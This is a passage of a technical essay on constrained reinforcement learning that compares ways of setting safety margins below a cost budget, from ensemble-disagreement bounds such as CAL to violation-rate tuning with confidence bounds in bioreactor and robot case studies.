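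That would explain why 5 gave more violations than 3, but not why return fell, since a looser limit normally allows more reward. The other two possibilities would explain the lower return but not the extra violations. Random variation could also have contributed, since Gao and colleagues ran only six random seeds per method.

A defender of fixed offsets can therefore reply that the experiment may not have tested one. In the same paper, Gao and colleagues also trained their full method on a goal-seeking task with limits of 0, 15 and 25, and report that it adapted to each. If the budget is 25, training with a limit of 15 amounts to a fixed offset of 10.

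But those runs kept the learned correction on, and it had already brought the critic's error close to zero. They show that an agent with a nearly unbiased critic follows a lower limit, but they do not test whether a lower limit makes up for a biased critic. A direct test would be to train the uncorrected algorithm at limits of 22, 20 and 10 and measure its true cost against a budget of 25.

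## The case for a margin that follows critic disagreement

A fixed offset stays the same throughout training and in every state, but the critic's error varies. Early in training, the critic has little data and its estimates can be far off. They should improve later in the states the agent visits often. An offset large enough to cover the early errors therefore wastes reward at the end of training, while one that suits the end is too small at the start.

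Supporters of a disagreement margin want its width to follow the error in the cost estimate. They train several cost critics and treat the spread of the predictions as a sign of how uncertain the estimate is. The margin is wide where the predictions differ and narrows as new data bring them together, so the final policy can use almost the whole budget. The designer chooses only a multiplier k, which has no units, so the same k can work for a budget of 5 or 500. A fixed offset of 3 would take up most of the first budget and almost none of the second.

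### From disagreement to a back-off

Wu and colleagues call their algorithm conservative augmented Lagrangian, or CAL. It trains E cost critics on the same data. The critics have the same architecture and differ only in their random initial weights. For a state s and action a, CAL estimates the cost as

Q̂_UCB(s, a) = Q̄(s, a) + k·σ(s, a),

where Q̄ is the mean of the E predictions and σ is their standard deviation.

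Suppose the budget is 25 and five critics predict costs of 18, 20, 21, 23 and 24 for an action, on the scale of a whole episode. Their mean is 21.2 and their standard deviation is 2.14. The bound is the mean plus k standard deviations. With k = 0.5 the bound is 22.3 and the action passes. With k = 2 the bound is 25.5 and the action fails, although no critic predicts a cost above 24. The action fails once k exceeds about 1.78.

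CAL doesn't check actions one at a time. It compares the budget with the average bound over a batch of states and actions. If σ̄ is the average disagreement in the batch, then

average of Q̄ + kσ̄ ≤ d exactly when average of Q̄ ≤ d − kσ̄.

The back-off is therefore b = kσ̄. If the five predictions above were typical of the batch, k = 0.5 would give a back-off of 1.07 and a training limit of 23.9. If the average disagreement later fell to 0.5, the back-off would automatically shrink to 0.25 and the limit would rise to 24.75.

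This margin covers the cost shortfall u when kσ̄ is at least u, where σ̄ is the average critic disagreement. With an average disagreement of 2.14, covering a shortfall of 3 requires a k of at least about 1.4, and k = 0.5 would cover only about a third of it. A designer who knew the ratio of shortfall to disagreement could set k to that ratio, but measuring the ratio requires measuring the shortfall.

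The term "upper confidence bound" can also suggest more confidence than k provides. If the true cost were normally distributed with the ensemble's mean and standard deviation, it would fall below the bound 98% of the time at k = 2 but only 69% of the time at k = 0.5.

Averaging the disagreement over states adds some caution that the budget doesn't require, because errors that cancel across states still widen the margin. For example, one critic might predict costs of 20 and 30 in two equally common states, while another predicts 30 and 20. Both put the policy's average cost at 25, so they agree on the quantity that the budget limits. But the standard deviation of their predictions is 5 in each state, so CAL's back-off is 5k.

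### How CAL trains with the bound

CAL builds on soft actor-critic and repeats five steps:

1. The agent acts with its current policy and stores the experience in the replay buffer.
2. On a batch from the buffer, the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the lower of two reward estimates and to reduce the cost bound, with a weight λ̃ on cost.
3. Each cost critic moves towards its own target, which is the observed cost plus γ times the next-state prediction of a slowly updated copy of the same critic.
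4. Two reward critics learn from the lower of their next-state predictions.
5. The multiplier λ rises if the average cost bound exceeds d and falls if it is below d.

Steps 2 and 5 use the margin, but the critics' targets in step 3 don't. The margin therefore doesn't build up through bootstrapping, but it also doesn't stop the minimization bias from building up inside each critic, so it has to cover whatever bias results.

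In step 2 the margin changes which actions the policy favours. Compare the action above, with a mean of 21.2 and a disagreement of 2.14, with another that has a mean of 22 and a disagreement of 1. The first has the lower cost bound at k = 0.5 (22.3 against 22.5), but the second has the lower bound at k = 2 (24 against 25.5). A fixed offset adds the same amount to both actions, so it cannot change their ranking.

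The weight λ̃ is the "augmented Lagrangian" part of the name. The plain multiplier lags behind the cost, so CAL gives the policy a weight that also responds to the current gap:

λ̃ = max(0, λ + c·(average bound − d)),

where c is a positive constant. It resembles the damped PID update, which also reacts to the current violation. On the critic's discounted scale, a budget of 25 is about 2.5. With λ = 1 and c = 10, an average bound of 2.55 gives a weight of 1.5, and a bound of 2.45 gives 0.5. At 2.4 or below, the policy ignores cost altogether, even though λ is still 1.

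Wu and colleagues argue that this term and the margin help each other. The term keeps the policy near one solution, so the agent gathers most of its data there. The critics then agree more in that region, the margin narrows, and the training limit moves up towards the budget. Wu and colleagues also prove that if c is large enough, a combined measure of how fast the policy and λ are changing falls steadily near a local optimum. The proof, which treats training as continuous in time, shows that training settles but not that the critics' estimates are accurate for the resulting policy.

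Their measurements fit this account on two tasks: Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed constraint, and PointButton2, in which a point robot presses buttons among obstacles. The critics' standard deviation fell towards zero during training, and the bound approached the true cost. CAL with k = 0.5 also swung less and broke the constraint less often during training than a version with a much larger k and no augmented term. Some of CAL's safety therefore comes from steadier training rather than from the margin.

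### Choosing k and the number of critics

Wu and colleagues give no formula for k. They set it to 0.8 on a task in which a point robot pushes a box and to 0.5 on every other benchmark task. They trained four critics on the robot locomotion tasks and six on the navigation tasks. The constant c varied more, from 10 on most tasks to 100 for a four-legged robot and 1,000 for two others.

They then varied each setting in turn, and k had the clearest effect. A larger k generally lowered the cost in both training and testing, but a k that was too large also limited reward. With k = 0, which removes the margin, violations were much more frequent. On PointButton2 and on CarButton1, a similar task with a harder-to-steer robot, the algorithm never settled on a policy within the limit. This is good evidence that the margin reduces violations, because the rest of the algorithm, including the augmented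 term, stayed the same.

Setting c to zero caused severe swings that hurt both reward and safety, while a very large c slowed the improvement in reward.

More critics generally lowered the cost, though the algorithm was not very sensitive to their number. The benefit was largest on CarButton2, the hardest of the three tasks in that comparison. More critics should give a more reliable measure of spread, but they also widen the margin slightly at the same k, because the formula for σ divides by E, which understates the spread in small groups. If the predictions were independent draws from a normal distribution, σ would average 80% of the true spread with four critics and 87% with six, so moving from four to six would widen the margin by about 9%.

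With little data, CAL also outperformed three off-policy algorithms on all the tasks in these benchmarks. It matched the reward of the best on-policy methods with far fewer samples, although one on-policy method achieved higher reward on several navigation tasks. No on-policy method met the constraint on every task.

Part of CAL's advantage came from training more on each data point. On most tasks, CAL made 20 updates per environment step, well above the default for the off-policy baselines. When Wu and colleagues raised the baselines' update rates on two tasks, reward improved but constraint satisfaction did not. They conclude that CAL's ability to use many updates safely is itself an advantage.

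### A test on an advertising platform

An agent controlling a simulated robot can correct its cost estimate quickly, because a policy that breaks the limit soon produces data showing the violation. Many deployed systems can't update their policies as often. Wu and colleagues tested CAL on a commercial advertising platform that could update its bidding policy only once a week.

The policy bids for advertising slots on behalf of advertisers, multiplying a standard bid by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. It tries to maximize the advertisers' total payments, subject to each advertiser's target return on investment. The test covered 47,244 advertisers and 204.8 million bidding records over four weeks. Each advertiser switched among policies from different algorithms, so differences between advertisers would not distort the comparison.

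The rivals were:

- SAC-PIDLag, which is soft actor-critic with the damped multiplier;
- worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which limits the average of the worst outcomes;
- CVPO, another off-policy method;
- CUP, an on-policy method.

The results for the third and fourth weeks, with payments on a normalized scale, were:

| Method | Payments, week 3 | Violation rate, week 3 | Payments, week 4 | Violation rate, week 4 |
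|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC | 0 | 22.57% | 25.61 | 22.70% |
| CVPO | 25.20 | 21.38% | 51.06 | 20.52% |
| CUP | 59.47 | 20.88% | 95.80 | 19.50% |
| SAC-PIDLag | 29.71 | 23.12% | 58.22 | 23.07% |
| CAL | 208.65 | 18.15% | 226.37 | 17.26% |

CAL brought in 3.5 times the payments of the best rival in week 3 and 2.4 times in week 4, with the lowest violation rate in both weeks. Here, a more cautious cost estimate did not mean giving up payments to satisfy the constraint.

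The test is weaker evidence for the margin than for the algorithm as a whole. Wu and colleagues did not run a version with k = 0 on the platform, so the augmented term or other differences could explain the gain. They also used a ratio of reward to cost instead of the usual comparison of cost with budget, because the target is a rate of return. The violation rate stayed above 17%, and the method does not aim for a particular violation rate.

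### Caution from other signals

Several related methods make the cost estimate cautious without measuring disagreement. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, use a single critic that estimates the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a fall. They add a term to its training loss that pushes estimates up for actions the current policy would take and down for actions in the stored data:

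α·(average Q̂ over the stored actions − average Q̂ over the policy's actions) + ½·(squared error against the usual target).

The resulting margin follows from setting the slope of this loss to zero. If the critic can fit each state and action separately, its estimate settles at

Q̂(s, a) = target + α·(π(a|s)/π_D(a|s) − 1),

where π(a|s) is how often the policy takes the action and π_D(a|s) is how often it appears in the stored data for that state. Suppose the policy takes an action 60% of the time, and the data contain it 20% of the time. The critic then raises its estimate by 2α. For an action that the policy takes 10% of the time and the data contain 40% of the time, it lowers the estimate by 0.75α. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the adjustment is never negative.

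Both the conservative critic's margin and CAL's should be wide when the policy starts taking unfamiliar actions. The conservative critic measures unfamiliarity directly, by comparing the policy with the stored data, so its margin shrinks as the data come to resemble the policy's behaviour. CAL infers unfamiliarity from how much its critics disagree.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also use the critic to screen the agent's actions. The agent draws an action and executes it only if the critic's estimate of its failure probability is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times, and if no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold is (1 − γ) times the gap between the allowed failure probability χ and the failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 10% and a previous failure rate of 5%, the threshold is 0.0005. If the previous failure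 rate exceeds χ, the threshold is negative, so no action can pass and the agent always takes the one with the lowest estimate.

They prove that, with high probability, the next policy's failure probability is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + (a term that grows with the size of the policy update),

where ζ is the sampling error and Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage. The term Δ/(1 − γ) acts as a back-off. With γ = 0.99, an average overestimate of just 0.001 lowers the bound by 0.1. In five simulated control domains, the method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods.

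WCSAC instead guards against the spread of outcomes. Wu and colleagues describe it as replacing the expected cost with the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst outcomes, and their comparison used the worst tenth. For a normally distributed cost, the average over the worst tenth is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations, so a mean of 21.2 and a standard deviation of 5 give an estimate of 30.0.

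Suppose a policy's episodes cost either 5 or 45 with equal probability, and five well-trained critics all predict the correct average of 25. The critics agree, so CAL adds no margin. The worst tenth of episodes cost 45 on average, so WCSAC does add one. More data can remove disagreement between critics but not the randomness in the outcomes, so WCSAC's margin would remain as training goes on.

WCSAC therefore better suits a designer who cares about bad episodes, while CAL suits one who cares about errors in estimating the average cost. WCSAC learns the variance of the cost by bootstrapping. Wu and colleagues found this less stable than taking the variance of an ensemble, as CAL does, and suggest that it is one reason for WCSAC's weaker results.

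The COX-Q algorithm, from Li and colleagues, combines both kinds of spread. It trains five cost critics, each predicting 25 or 32 quantiles of the cost distribution instead of one average. On the speed-limited tasks, the algorithm pools the quantiles from all critics, sorts them and discards some of the lowest before forming the learning target. If the pooled predictions are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 12, their mean is 3, and discarding the lowest two raises it to 3.75. This margin exists even if all the critics agree, because it depends on how much the predicted outcomes vary.

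On navigation tasks with rare costs, discarding too many quantiles can suppress learning, so Li and colleagues keep them all. For each quantile, they add a multiple of the standard deviation across critics to the mean, then average the results over the upper part of the distribution. The policy and λ both use this bound.

COX-Q uses disagreement to make policy updates more cautious, but also to encourage exploration during data collection. When the agent gathers data, it subtracts three standard deviations from each cost quantile to find actions that might turn out to be low-cost, and it caps the size of each exploratory step so that the expected cost stays within the limit.

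### Where the margin acts

CAL adds the margin after the critics have made their predictions. *COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) also adds it to the critics' learning targets, where bootstrapping multiplies it. A margin in the targets can offset the minimization bias as it builds up, but excess margin can build up too. With γ = 0.99, a constant bias or excess grows 99-fold.

COP-Q mainly addresses how caution about cost interacts with caution about reward. Most off-policy methods lower the reward estimate and raise the cost estimate separately. But a critic that is too pessimistic about one may be too optimistic about the other, so assuming the worst about both can be too conservative. COP-Q uses at least three critics, each of which predicts both quantities, and measures how their reward and cost errors vary together. It first sets the cost estimate using only the critics' disagreement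 about cost, then uses the correlation to adjust how much it lowers the reward estimate.

With a budget, the formula gives a cost estimate of

mean prediction + β·σ_C·λ/√(1 + λ²),

where σ_C is the disagreement about cost, and β plays the role of k. The margin therefore depends on the multiplier. It is 0.71βσ_C when λ is 1, and 0.10βσ_C when λ is 0.1. It disappears when λ is zero, so a policy that is comfortably within its budget pays no penalty for disagreement about cost.

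On tasks where a fall ends the episode and the agent weighs safety and reward equally, the deduction from the reward estimate is βσ_R(ρ + √(1 − ρ²))/√2, where σ_R is the disagreement about reward and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. With no correlation, the deduction is 0.71βσ_R. For a simulated humanoid, the measured correlation was −0.41, which halves the deduction to 0.36βσ_R. Over 1,000 test episodes, the COP-Q humanoid fell 31 times on average, against 912 times for separate pairs of critics. For a four-legged robot, with a correlation of −0.05, the two methods were about equal, with 23 and 22 falls.

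COP-Q lost this safety advantage over separate critics when the safety signal was only a yes or no for whether the robot was upright. The critics' safety predictions became almost identical, the correlation was hard to estimate, and training was unstable for the hopper and the humanoid.

A margin can also act after training, when the agent chooses each action. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that adapt to new tasks by reading their own interaction history, with their network parameters frozen. The paper's shield compares the highest prediction from an ensemble of cost critics with the budget remaining in the episode. If that prediction exceeds the budget by x, the shield multiplies the action's weight by e^(−x); otherwise the action keeps its full weight.

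In the example with five critics, the highest predicted cost is 24. When 25 of the cost limit remains, the action keeps its full weight. After the agent incurs a cost of 3, only 22 remains, so the same prediction exceeds it by 2 and the weight falls to 14%. Because the shield subtracts the actual costs so far from the limit, it corrects for some earlier underestimates, which a margin fixed before the episode can't do.

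The maximum is also an upper confidence bound, but its k varies. For two critics, it equals the mean plus one standard deviation. For five critics, it lies between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations above the mean, depending on how the predictions are spaced, and in the example it is 1.31 above. Using the maximum means the designer doesn't have to choose k but also can't control it.

Kwon and colleagues added the shield to an existing agent called SCARED and tested it on five tasks. On a grid-like navigation task, average return rose from 0.62 to 0.90 and cost fell from 1.66 to 0.87. On a speed-limited four-legged robot, return rose from 248 to 324 and cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34. On a two-legged running robot, cost fell from 1.84 to 0.35, but return also fell, from 253 to 154, because the shield was too cautious. On two other navigation tasks, the shielded agent had a higher cost than SCARED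 at first and a lower one only in the second or third episode. It also exceeded budgets close to zero, where even small errors matter.

An agent that learns only from a fixed dataset can't gather new data to reduce the disagreement among its critics. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, use the same formula as CAL in this setting, with four critics and k = 2, four times CAL's usual value. They also train a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to imitate the policy that collected the data, and penalize the agent for straying from it.

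Their algorithm uses the bound to choose what to optimize. At the start of training, it optimizes only reward when the bound is below 80% of the budget, only cost when the bound is above 120%, and a combination of the two in between. The 20% slack on each side shrinks to zero during training. Early on, the slack works against the margin, because the algorithm doesn't focus entirely on reducing cost until the bound is 20% over budget.

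On four speed-limited robots, the costs of Guo and colleagues' method were 89%, 0%, 79% and 30% of the budget. None of the six methods compared with it stayed within budget on all four. Guo and colleagues also trained the cost critics to overestimate, so their results don't isolate the effect of disagreement.

### Unused budget

The main complaint against these margins is that they often leave much of the budget unused, as the 0% and 30% figures illustrate. On the speed-limited tasks, COX-Q had a limit of 5 speeding steps per episode, and its test cost fell quickly to nearly zero. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage over on-policy methods. For a designer willing to accept a cost of 5, it amounts to a back-off of almost the whole budget. As with a fixed offset, each unused unit of budget lowers the return by at least λ*, the multiplier at the optimum.

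Some of that gap has other causes. The humanoid robot never walked fast enough to reach its speed threshold under any of the baseline methods, so its low cost had nothing to do with a margin. COX-Q's cost was close to the limit while it explored deliberately to gather data, and near zero in test episodes. Its returns were high compared with those of the other algorithms, but the result leaves open how much higher they could have been if it had used the rest of its cost budget.

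CAL showed the same pattern in other researchers' experiments. In the COP-Q experiments on four navigation tasks with a limit of 10, CAL settled at a cost of nearly zero and earned substantially less reward than COP-Q, which also ended below or close to the limit. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to separate caution about reward and cost. COP-Q may also have benefited from a cost margin that shrinks with λ. The same group proposed COP-Q and COX-Q, so CAL's poor results come from researchers with a rival method to promote, as do most comparisons in this field.

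The cause may be the kind of cost signal. In Wu and colleagues' locomotion tasks, the cost was the robot's speed, which varies continuously. In the COX-Q tests, the cost at each step was either 0 or 1, and Li and colleagues found that CAL's usual 20 updates per environment step quickly made the policy too cautious, so they reduced it to one. A value of k that works at one update rate or for one kind of cost may therefore be too large for another, even though k has no units.

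A margin has little room when the budget is close to zero. Li and colleagues trained simulated cars with a cost of 10 for each collision or other serious error and a limit of 0.01 per episode, which allows one such event in a thousand episodes. At an intersection without traffic lights, CAL had 23 collisions in 2,000 test runs, compared with 33 for soft actor-critic with a plain multiplier. COX-Q had 12 collisions and two other unsafe events. Its average cost was therefore 0.07, seven times the limit. Each method had only one training run, so the differences could partly be luck.

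## The case for tuning the limit to measured violations

A designer cannot work out from CAL's formula which k would produce a chosen violation rate. Supporters of the third position argue that the right margin is the smallest one that produces the violation rate the designer wants, so the designer should measure the rate and solve for the margin.

With this approach, the designer doesn't have to know why episodes go over budget. In the earlier example that needed a back-off of 11.2, a designer who raises b until only 5% of test episodes go over budget ends up near 11.2 without measuring the spread of episode costs or the critic's shortfall. The search still works if the spread or the shortfall changes as b grows, because the designer tests the policy that each b produces.

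The drawback is the number of experiments, because each candidate back-off normally needs a newly trained policy and enough test episodes to measure a small violation rate. The rate also ignores severity, so an episode with a cost of 26 counts the same as one with a cost of 70.

### Searching for the smallest back-off

Petsagkourakis and colleagues call their version of this search chance constrained policy optimization, or CCPO. They tested it on a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria make the pigment phycocyanin. The policy sets the light intensity and the nitrate inflow at 12 points in each run and earns reward for the final pigment concentration. A run is safe only if, at every step, the nitrate concentration stays below 800 and the pigment stays below 1.1% of the biomass. The same search would work for a cumulative budget, with a run counting as a violation when its total cost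 exceeds d.

CCPO has four steps:

1. Train a policy with no back-off.
2. Simulate 1,000 runs of that policy and use them to set an initial back-off for each constraint at each time step.
3. Multiply the initial back-offs by a scaling factor for each constraint, retrain the policy, and measure how often it stays safe in 1,000 simulated runs. Do this for five starting guesses.
4. Use the results so far to choose the next scaling factors, then retrain and measure again. Stop when the satisfaction rate is close enough to the target.

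The initial back-off in step 2 is the difference between a high percentile of the constraint value and its mean. For example, if the nitrate constraint is g = nitrate/800 − 1 ≤ 0, and at some time step g has a mean of −0.02 and a 99th percentile of 0.03, the initial back-off is 0.05. If the retrained policy keeps the mean of g at −0.05 and the spread doesn't change, 99% of runs will meet the constraint at that time step.

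That is only a starting point, because each run has 24 such checks (two constraints at 12 steps). If each check fails 1% of the time, up to 24% of runs could fail at least one. Tuning the two scaling factors corrects for this and is much easier than tuning 24 separate back-offs.

CCPO has no multiplier and no cost critic. During training, it subtracts a penalty with a fixed weight from the reward whenever g + b is above zero. If the weight is too small, the policy will break the constraints, and the search will compensate with a larger back-off. Petsagkourakis and colleagues' guarantee holds for any weight because it rests on testing the final policy, so it covers that policy and not the back-off. Another policy trained with the same back-offs might behave differently and would need its own test.

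Step 4 uses Bayesian optimization, a search method for problems where each trial takes a lot of computation. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of any untried scaling and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The score is the squared difference between a cautious estimate of the satisfaction rate and the target, so lower is better. The next trial is the scaling with the lowest predicted score minus three standard deviations. The search therefore tries both scalings with low predicted scores and scalings whose scores are uncertain.

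The search took at most 13 rounds in both of Petsagkourakis and colleagues' case studies. Each round starts from the previous policy, which saves time, but still takes up to 200 policy updates with 1,000 simulated runs each, or 200,000 runs for one candidate.

### How many runs a guarantee needs

The share of safe runs in a test is only an estimate of the true satisfaction rate. CCPO therefore aims at a lower bound on the true rate, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Suppose k of S runs break a constraint. The bound uses the highest true violation rate v that is still compatible with so few violations, which is the v that solves

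P(at most k violations in S runs, if the true rate is v) = ε.

The true satisfaction rate is then at least 1 − v with confidence 1 − ε. In closed form,

F_lb = 1 − B⁻¹(1 − ε; k + 1, S − k),

where B⁻¹ is the quantile function of the beta distribution with the two parameters after the semicolon.

The CCPO paper has ε where this formula has 1 − ε, which must be a misprint. With 2 violations in 1,000 runs and ε = 0.01, the printed version gives a lower bound of 0.9996, above the measured satisfaction rate of 0.998. The same group's earlier paper, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, 2020), has the standard form. Its search is also simpler, repeatedly halving an interval to find one scaling factor for all the back-offs.

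If 1,000 runs produce no violations, the 99% confidence lower bound on the probability of satisfying the constraints is 0.9954. The bound falls to 0.9916 with two violations and to 0.98999 with three. So 1,000 runs can certify 99% satisfaction only if at most two of them violate a constraint.

A good policy can easily fail such a test. Suppose the true violation rate is 0.5%, half of what the designer allows. The table shows how the policy's chance of passing depends on the number of test runs.

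| Test runs | Most violations allowed | Chance that the policy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 459 | 0 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 12% |
| 2,000 | 9 | 46% |
| 5,000 | 33 | 95% |

When a test has few runs, the designer has to choose a larger back-off than the policy needs to pass it. More test runs would shrink this part of the margin, which is unrelated to critic error or varying episode costs. The number of runs needed rises quickly for stricter targets, and certifying a satisfaction rate of 99.99% takes about 46,000 runs without a single violation.

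CCPO's stopping rule is looser than its guarantee. The search stops when the squared difference between the lower bound and the target is below 0.0001, so the bound can be up to 0.01 above or below the target. With a 99% target, it accepts a bound of about 0.98, which a policy with nine violations in 1,000 runs can reach. It also accepts a policy with no violations, even if a much smaller back-off would have been sufficient. For targets this strict, the search finds a back-off that is roughly large enough but not necessarily the smallest. It would be better to keep only the candidates whose lower bound reaches the target and choose the one with the highest reward.

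### Tuning after training

Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, found a way to avoid retraining. Their algorithm trains one network to predict future reward and one for each constraint to predict the worst value that constraint will reach between now and the end of the run. They compare this prediction to an oracle and give the example of a car accelerating towards a wall, which has to start braking long before it gets there.

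The algorithm then chooses the action with the highest predicted reward among those for which the predicted worst value plus the back-off b is at most zero. It uses b only to choose actions, so the designer can change b after training and measure the violation rate again with the same networks.

The last step is to find the b at which the satisfaction rate equals the target. Pan and colleagues use Broyden's method, which estimates from earlier trials how quickly the rate changes with b and uses that estimate to choose the next b. For example, if 60% of runs are safe at b = 0 and 90% are safe at b = 10, the rate rises by 3 percentage points per unit, so for a 99% target the next trial is b = 13. The rate usually rises more slowly as it nears 100%, so the method may need several more trials.

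Pan and colleagues tested their method on the same bioreactor and on a chemical reactor whose temperature has to stay below 420 kelvin and volume below 800 litres. Petsagkourakis and colleagues also ran a second version of the bioreactor study, in which the policy trained on a Gaussian process model fitted to only eight runs. The table compares the four results.

| Study and task | Allowed violation rate | Violation rate without back-off | Violation rate with back-off | Output without back-off | Output with back-off |
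|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues, bioreactor with known equations | 1% | 49% | 0% | 0.167 | 0.163 |
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues, bioreactor with fitted model | 5% | 76% | 3% | 0.171 | 0.153 |
| Pan and colleagues, bioreactor | 1% | 82% | 1% | 0.169 | 0.166 |
| Pan and colleagues, chemical reactor | 10% | 44% | 9% | 680 | 532 |

Without a back-off, the policies broke a constraint in 44% to 82% of runs, as policies that run at a limit usually do.

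Output fell by about 2% in the first and third rows, 11% in the second and 22% in the fourth. Part of this loss was unavoidable, because the policies without back-offs got some of their output by breaking the constraints. The chemical reactor is the harder task, and its back-off reduced output substantially even though Pan and colleagues allowed ten times as many violations as on the bioreactor.

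These results show that the search can bring the violation rate down to the target in simulation, but they are weaker evidence that the reported rates are exact. Pan and colleagues aim at the measured rate, not at a lower bound, and report violation rates from 400 runs. If four of those runs broke a constraint, the true rate could be as high as 2.9% at 99% confidence, almost three times the target.

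Pan and colleagues compared their method with nonlinear model predictive control, a standard technique in the chemical industry that replans at every step using a model of the process. The predictive controller broke a constraint in 53% of runs on the bioreactor and 66% on the chemical reactor. It produced slightly more than the tuned policies on the first task and much more on the second. But their version planned as if the process had no random variation, so the comparison mainly shows that ignoring this variation is unsafe.

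A bioreactor run lasts 240 hours, so 1,000 test runs in one real reactor would take about 27 years. The search therefore depends on a simulator, and the violation rates it measures are accurate only to the extent that the simulator matches the real process.

### Starting from the model's own uncertainty

Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, calculate the initial back-offs with a formula instead of estimating them from simulated runs. They fitted a Gaussian process model to 32 simulated batches from a process in which microalgae make lutein, another pigment. The model gives a standard deviation s for each constraint at each time step, and the initial back-off is

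s · √((1 − ι)/ι),

where ι is the violation probability that the designer allows for that constraint. The formula comes from the Cantelli inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, and this generality makes the back-off very large. Mowbray and colleagues wanted 99.9% satisfaction across three constraints, so ι was 0.00033 and the initial back-off was 55 standard deviations. With a normal distribution, 3.4 would be enough. Bayesian optimization then multiplies each back-off by a factor between 0 and 1.

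They choose the factors by maximizing a score. The score is the average output minus a tenth of its standard deviation, all multiplied by exp(−U), where U is the squared difference between the lower bound on satisfaction and the target. With these settings, missing the target lowers the score surprisingly little. A lower bound of 0.90 instead of 0.999 reduces it by 1%, and a bound of 0.50 reduces it by 22%. A candidate that violated constraints in nearly a tenth of its runs could therefore win the search with 1% more output.

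In the case study, the final policy satisfied every constraint in all 500 test runs, both on the fitted model and on the equations that stood in for the real process. Its average objective was 15.23, about 8% below that of a plan computed in advance without allowing for uncertainty, but that plan satisfied the constraints in fewer than 7% of runs.

Five hundred safe runs are too few to confirm a 99.9% target. At 99% confidence, they give a lower bound of 0.991 on the probability of a safe run, although Mowbray and colleagues report a bound of 1.0. Confirming the target at that confidence would take 4,603 runs without a violation.

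### Testing many candidates

The 99% confidence level applies to one policy that the designer tests once. A search tests many policies and keeps one that passes, and some may pass by luck. The same selection effect makes the lowest of several cost estimates too low. If each of 13 tests has a 1% chance of passing a policy that misses the target, the chance that at least one does so can be as high as 13%, so all 13 results together are guaranteed with only 87% confidence.

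The problem is smaller than this in the example of 1,000 runs and a 99% target, because the number of violations must be a whole number. A policy with a true satisfaction rate of exactly 99% has a 0.27% chance of two or fewer violations, so 13 such policies have at most a 3.5% chance of producing a false pass.

The problem is worse with CCPO's stopping rule because it accepts up to nine violations. If the search tries 13 policies that are each safe in only 98.5% of runs, each has about a 7% chance of nine or fewer violations, so the chance that at least one is accepted is about 60%.

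The simplest remedy is to test the final policy on runs that played no part in the search. The designer can then reuse the search runs freely, because the guarantee comes only from the final test. If the policy fails and the designer goes back to tuning, the allowed error probability has to be split across all the final tests. For example, the designer could allow 0.5% for the first test, 0.25% for the second and keep halving it, so that the total never exceeds 1%.

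The alternative is to use a stricter ε in every test. Dividing 1% by 13 gives 0.077%, and at that level 1,000 runs certify 99% satisfaction only if at most one of them breaks a constraint. Each test is then harder to pass, which also increases the back-off.

Conformal calibration, a statistical method for setting thresholds from test data, could replace the percentile that CCPO uses for its initial back-offs. The designer would record the worst constraint value in each of 1,000 runs and sort the values from lowest to highest. If a new run comes from the same policy and the same process, its worst value will exceed the 991st with a probability of at most 1%, whatever the distribution. But tightening the limit and retraining produces a different policy, and the threshold no longer applies to it. The designer would have to calibrate again after each round and would still need a final test.

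### Limits that move during training

A search that retrains the agent for every candidate limit uses only the result of each finished run. Several methods instead adjust the limit during training, so one run is enough.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, start with a strict limit and gradually relax it. They had noticed that agents with lower budgets usually have smaller bursts of cost early in training. Their method, Simmer, also gives the agent its remaining budget. This matters when, for example, two safe routes to a goal cross. A robot at the crossing has to know which route it came by, because switching routes could exceed the budget.

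In its simplest form, Simmer follows a fixed schedule. On the Safety Gym robot tasks, the limit rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. A fixed schedule can't react if the agent starts to overspend, so Sootla and colleagues added a proportional-integral controller, a standard tool in engineering. After each round of training, it computes the error e, which is the scheduled limit minus the measured cost, and changes the training limit by

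K_p · e + K_i · (sum of recent errors),

up to a maximum step size. Suppose the scheduled limit is 25 and the measured cost is 28, so the error is −3. With the gains that Sootla and colleagues used on a pendulum task (K_p = 0.01 and K_i = 0.005), the training limit falls by 0.045 after the first round and by 0.06 after the second if the cost stays at 28.

The controller stops moving the limit only when the measured cost matches the schedule. If the critic kept underestimating cost by 3, the training limit would settle at about 22, offsetting the error without anyone having to estimate it. This would correct only the average cost, though. To control the violation rate, the controller would have to track the measured rate or a high percentile of cost. On the pendulum task, Sootla and colleagues required every episode to stay within the budget, so their controller tracked the worst episode.

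A second version of Simmer needs less tuning by hand. It uses a small reinforcement learning agent to lower, keep or raise the limit. The agent earns the most reward for lowering the limit after an unsafe round and raising it after a very safe one. On the pendulum, both versions reduced the number of episodes that violated the constraint, and the controller-based version did better. Neither prevented a burst of violations at the start of training.

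Sootla and colleagues compared PID Lagrangian with and without the fixed schedule on six Safety Gym tasks. The schedule made training safer. With the point robot on the goal-seeking task, for example, the average cost over the whole of training was 17.7 per 1,000 steps with the schedule and 25.1 without it. But that reduction is about what the schedule itself implies, since its values of 10, 15, 20 and 25 average 17.5.

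The schedule did not make the final policies safer. Their average cost was slightly above 25 on three of the six tasks, compared with one for the plain version, and all of these differences were within the noise. This is expected, because the schedule ends at the full budget and leaves the final policy with no back-off.

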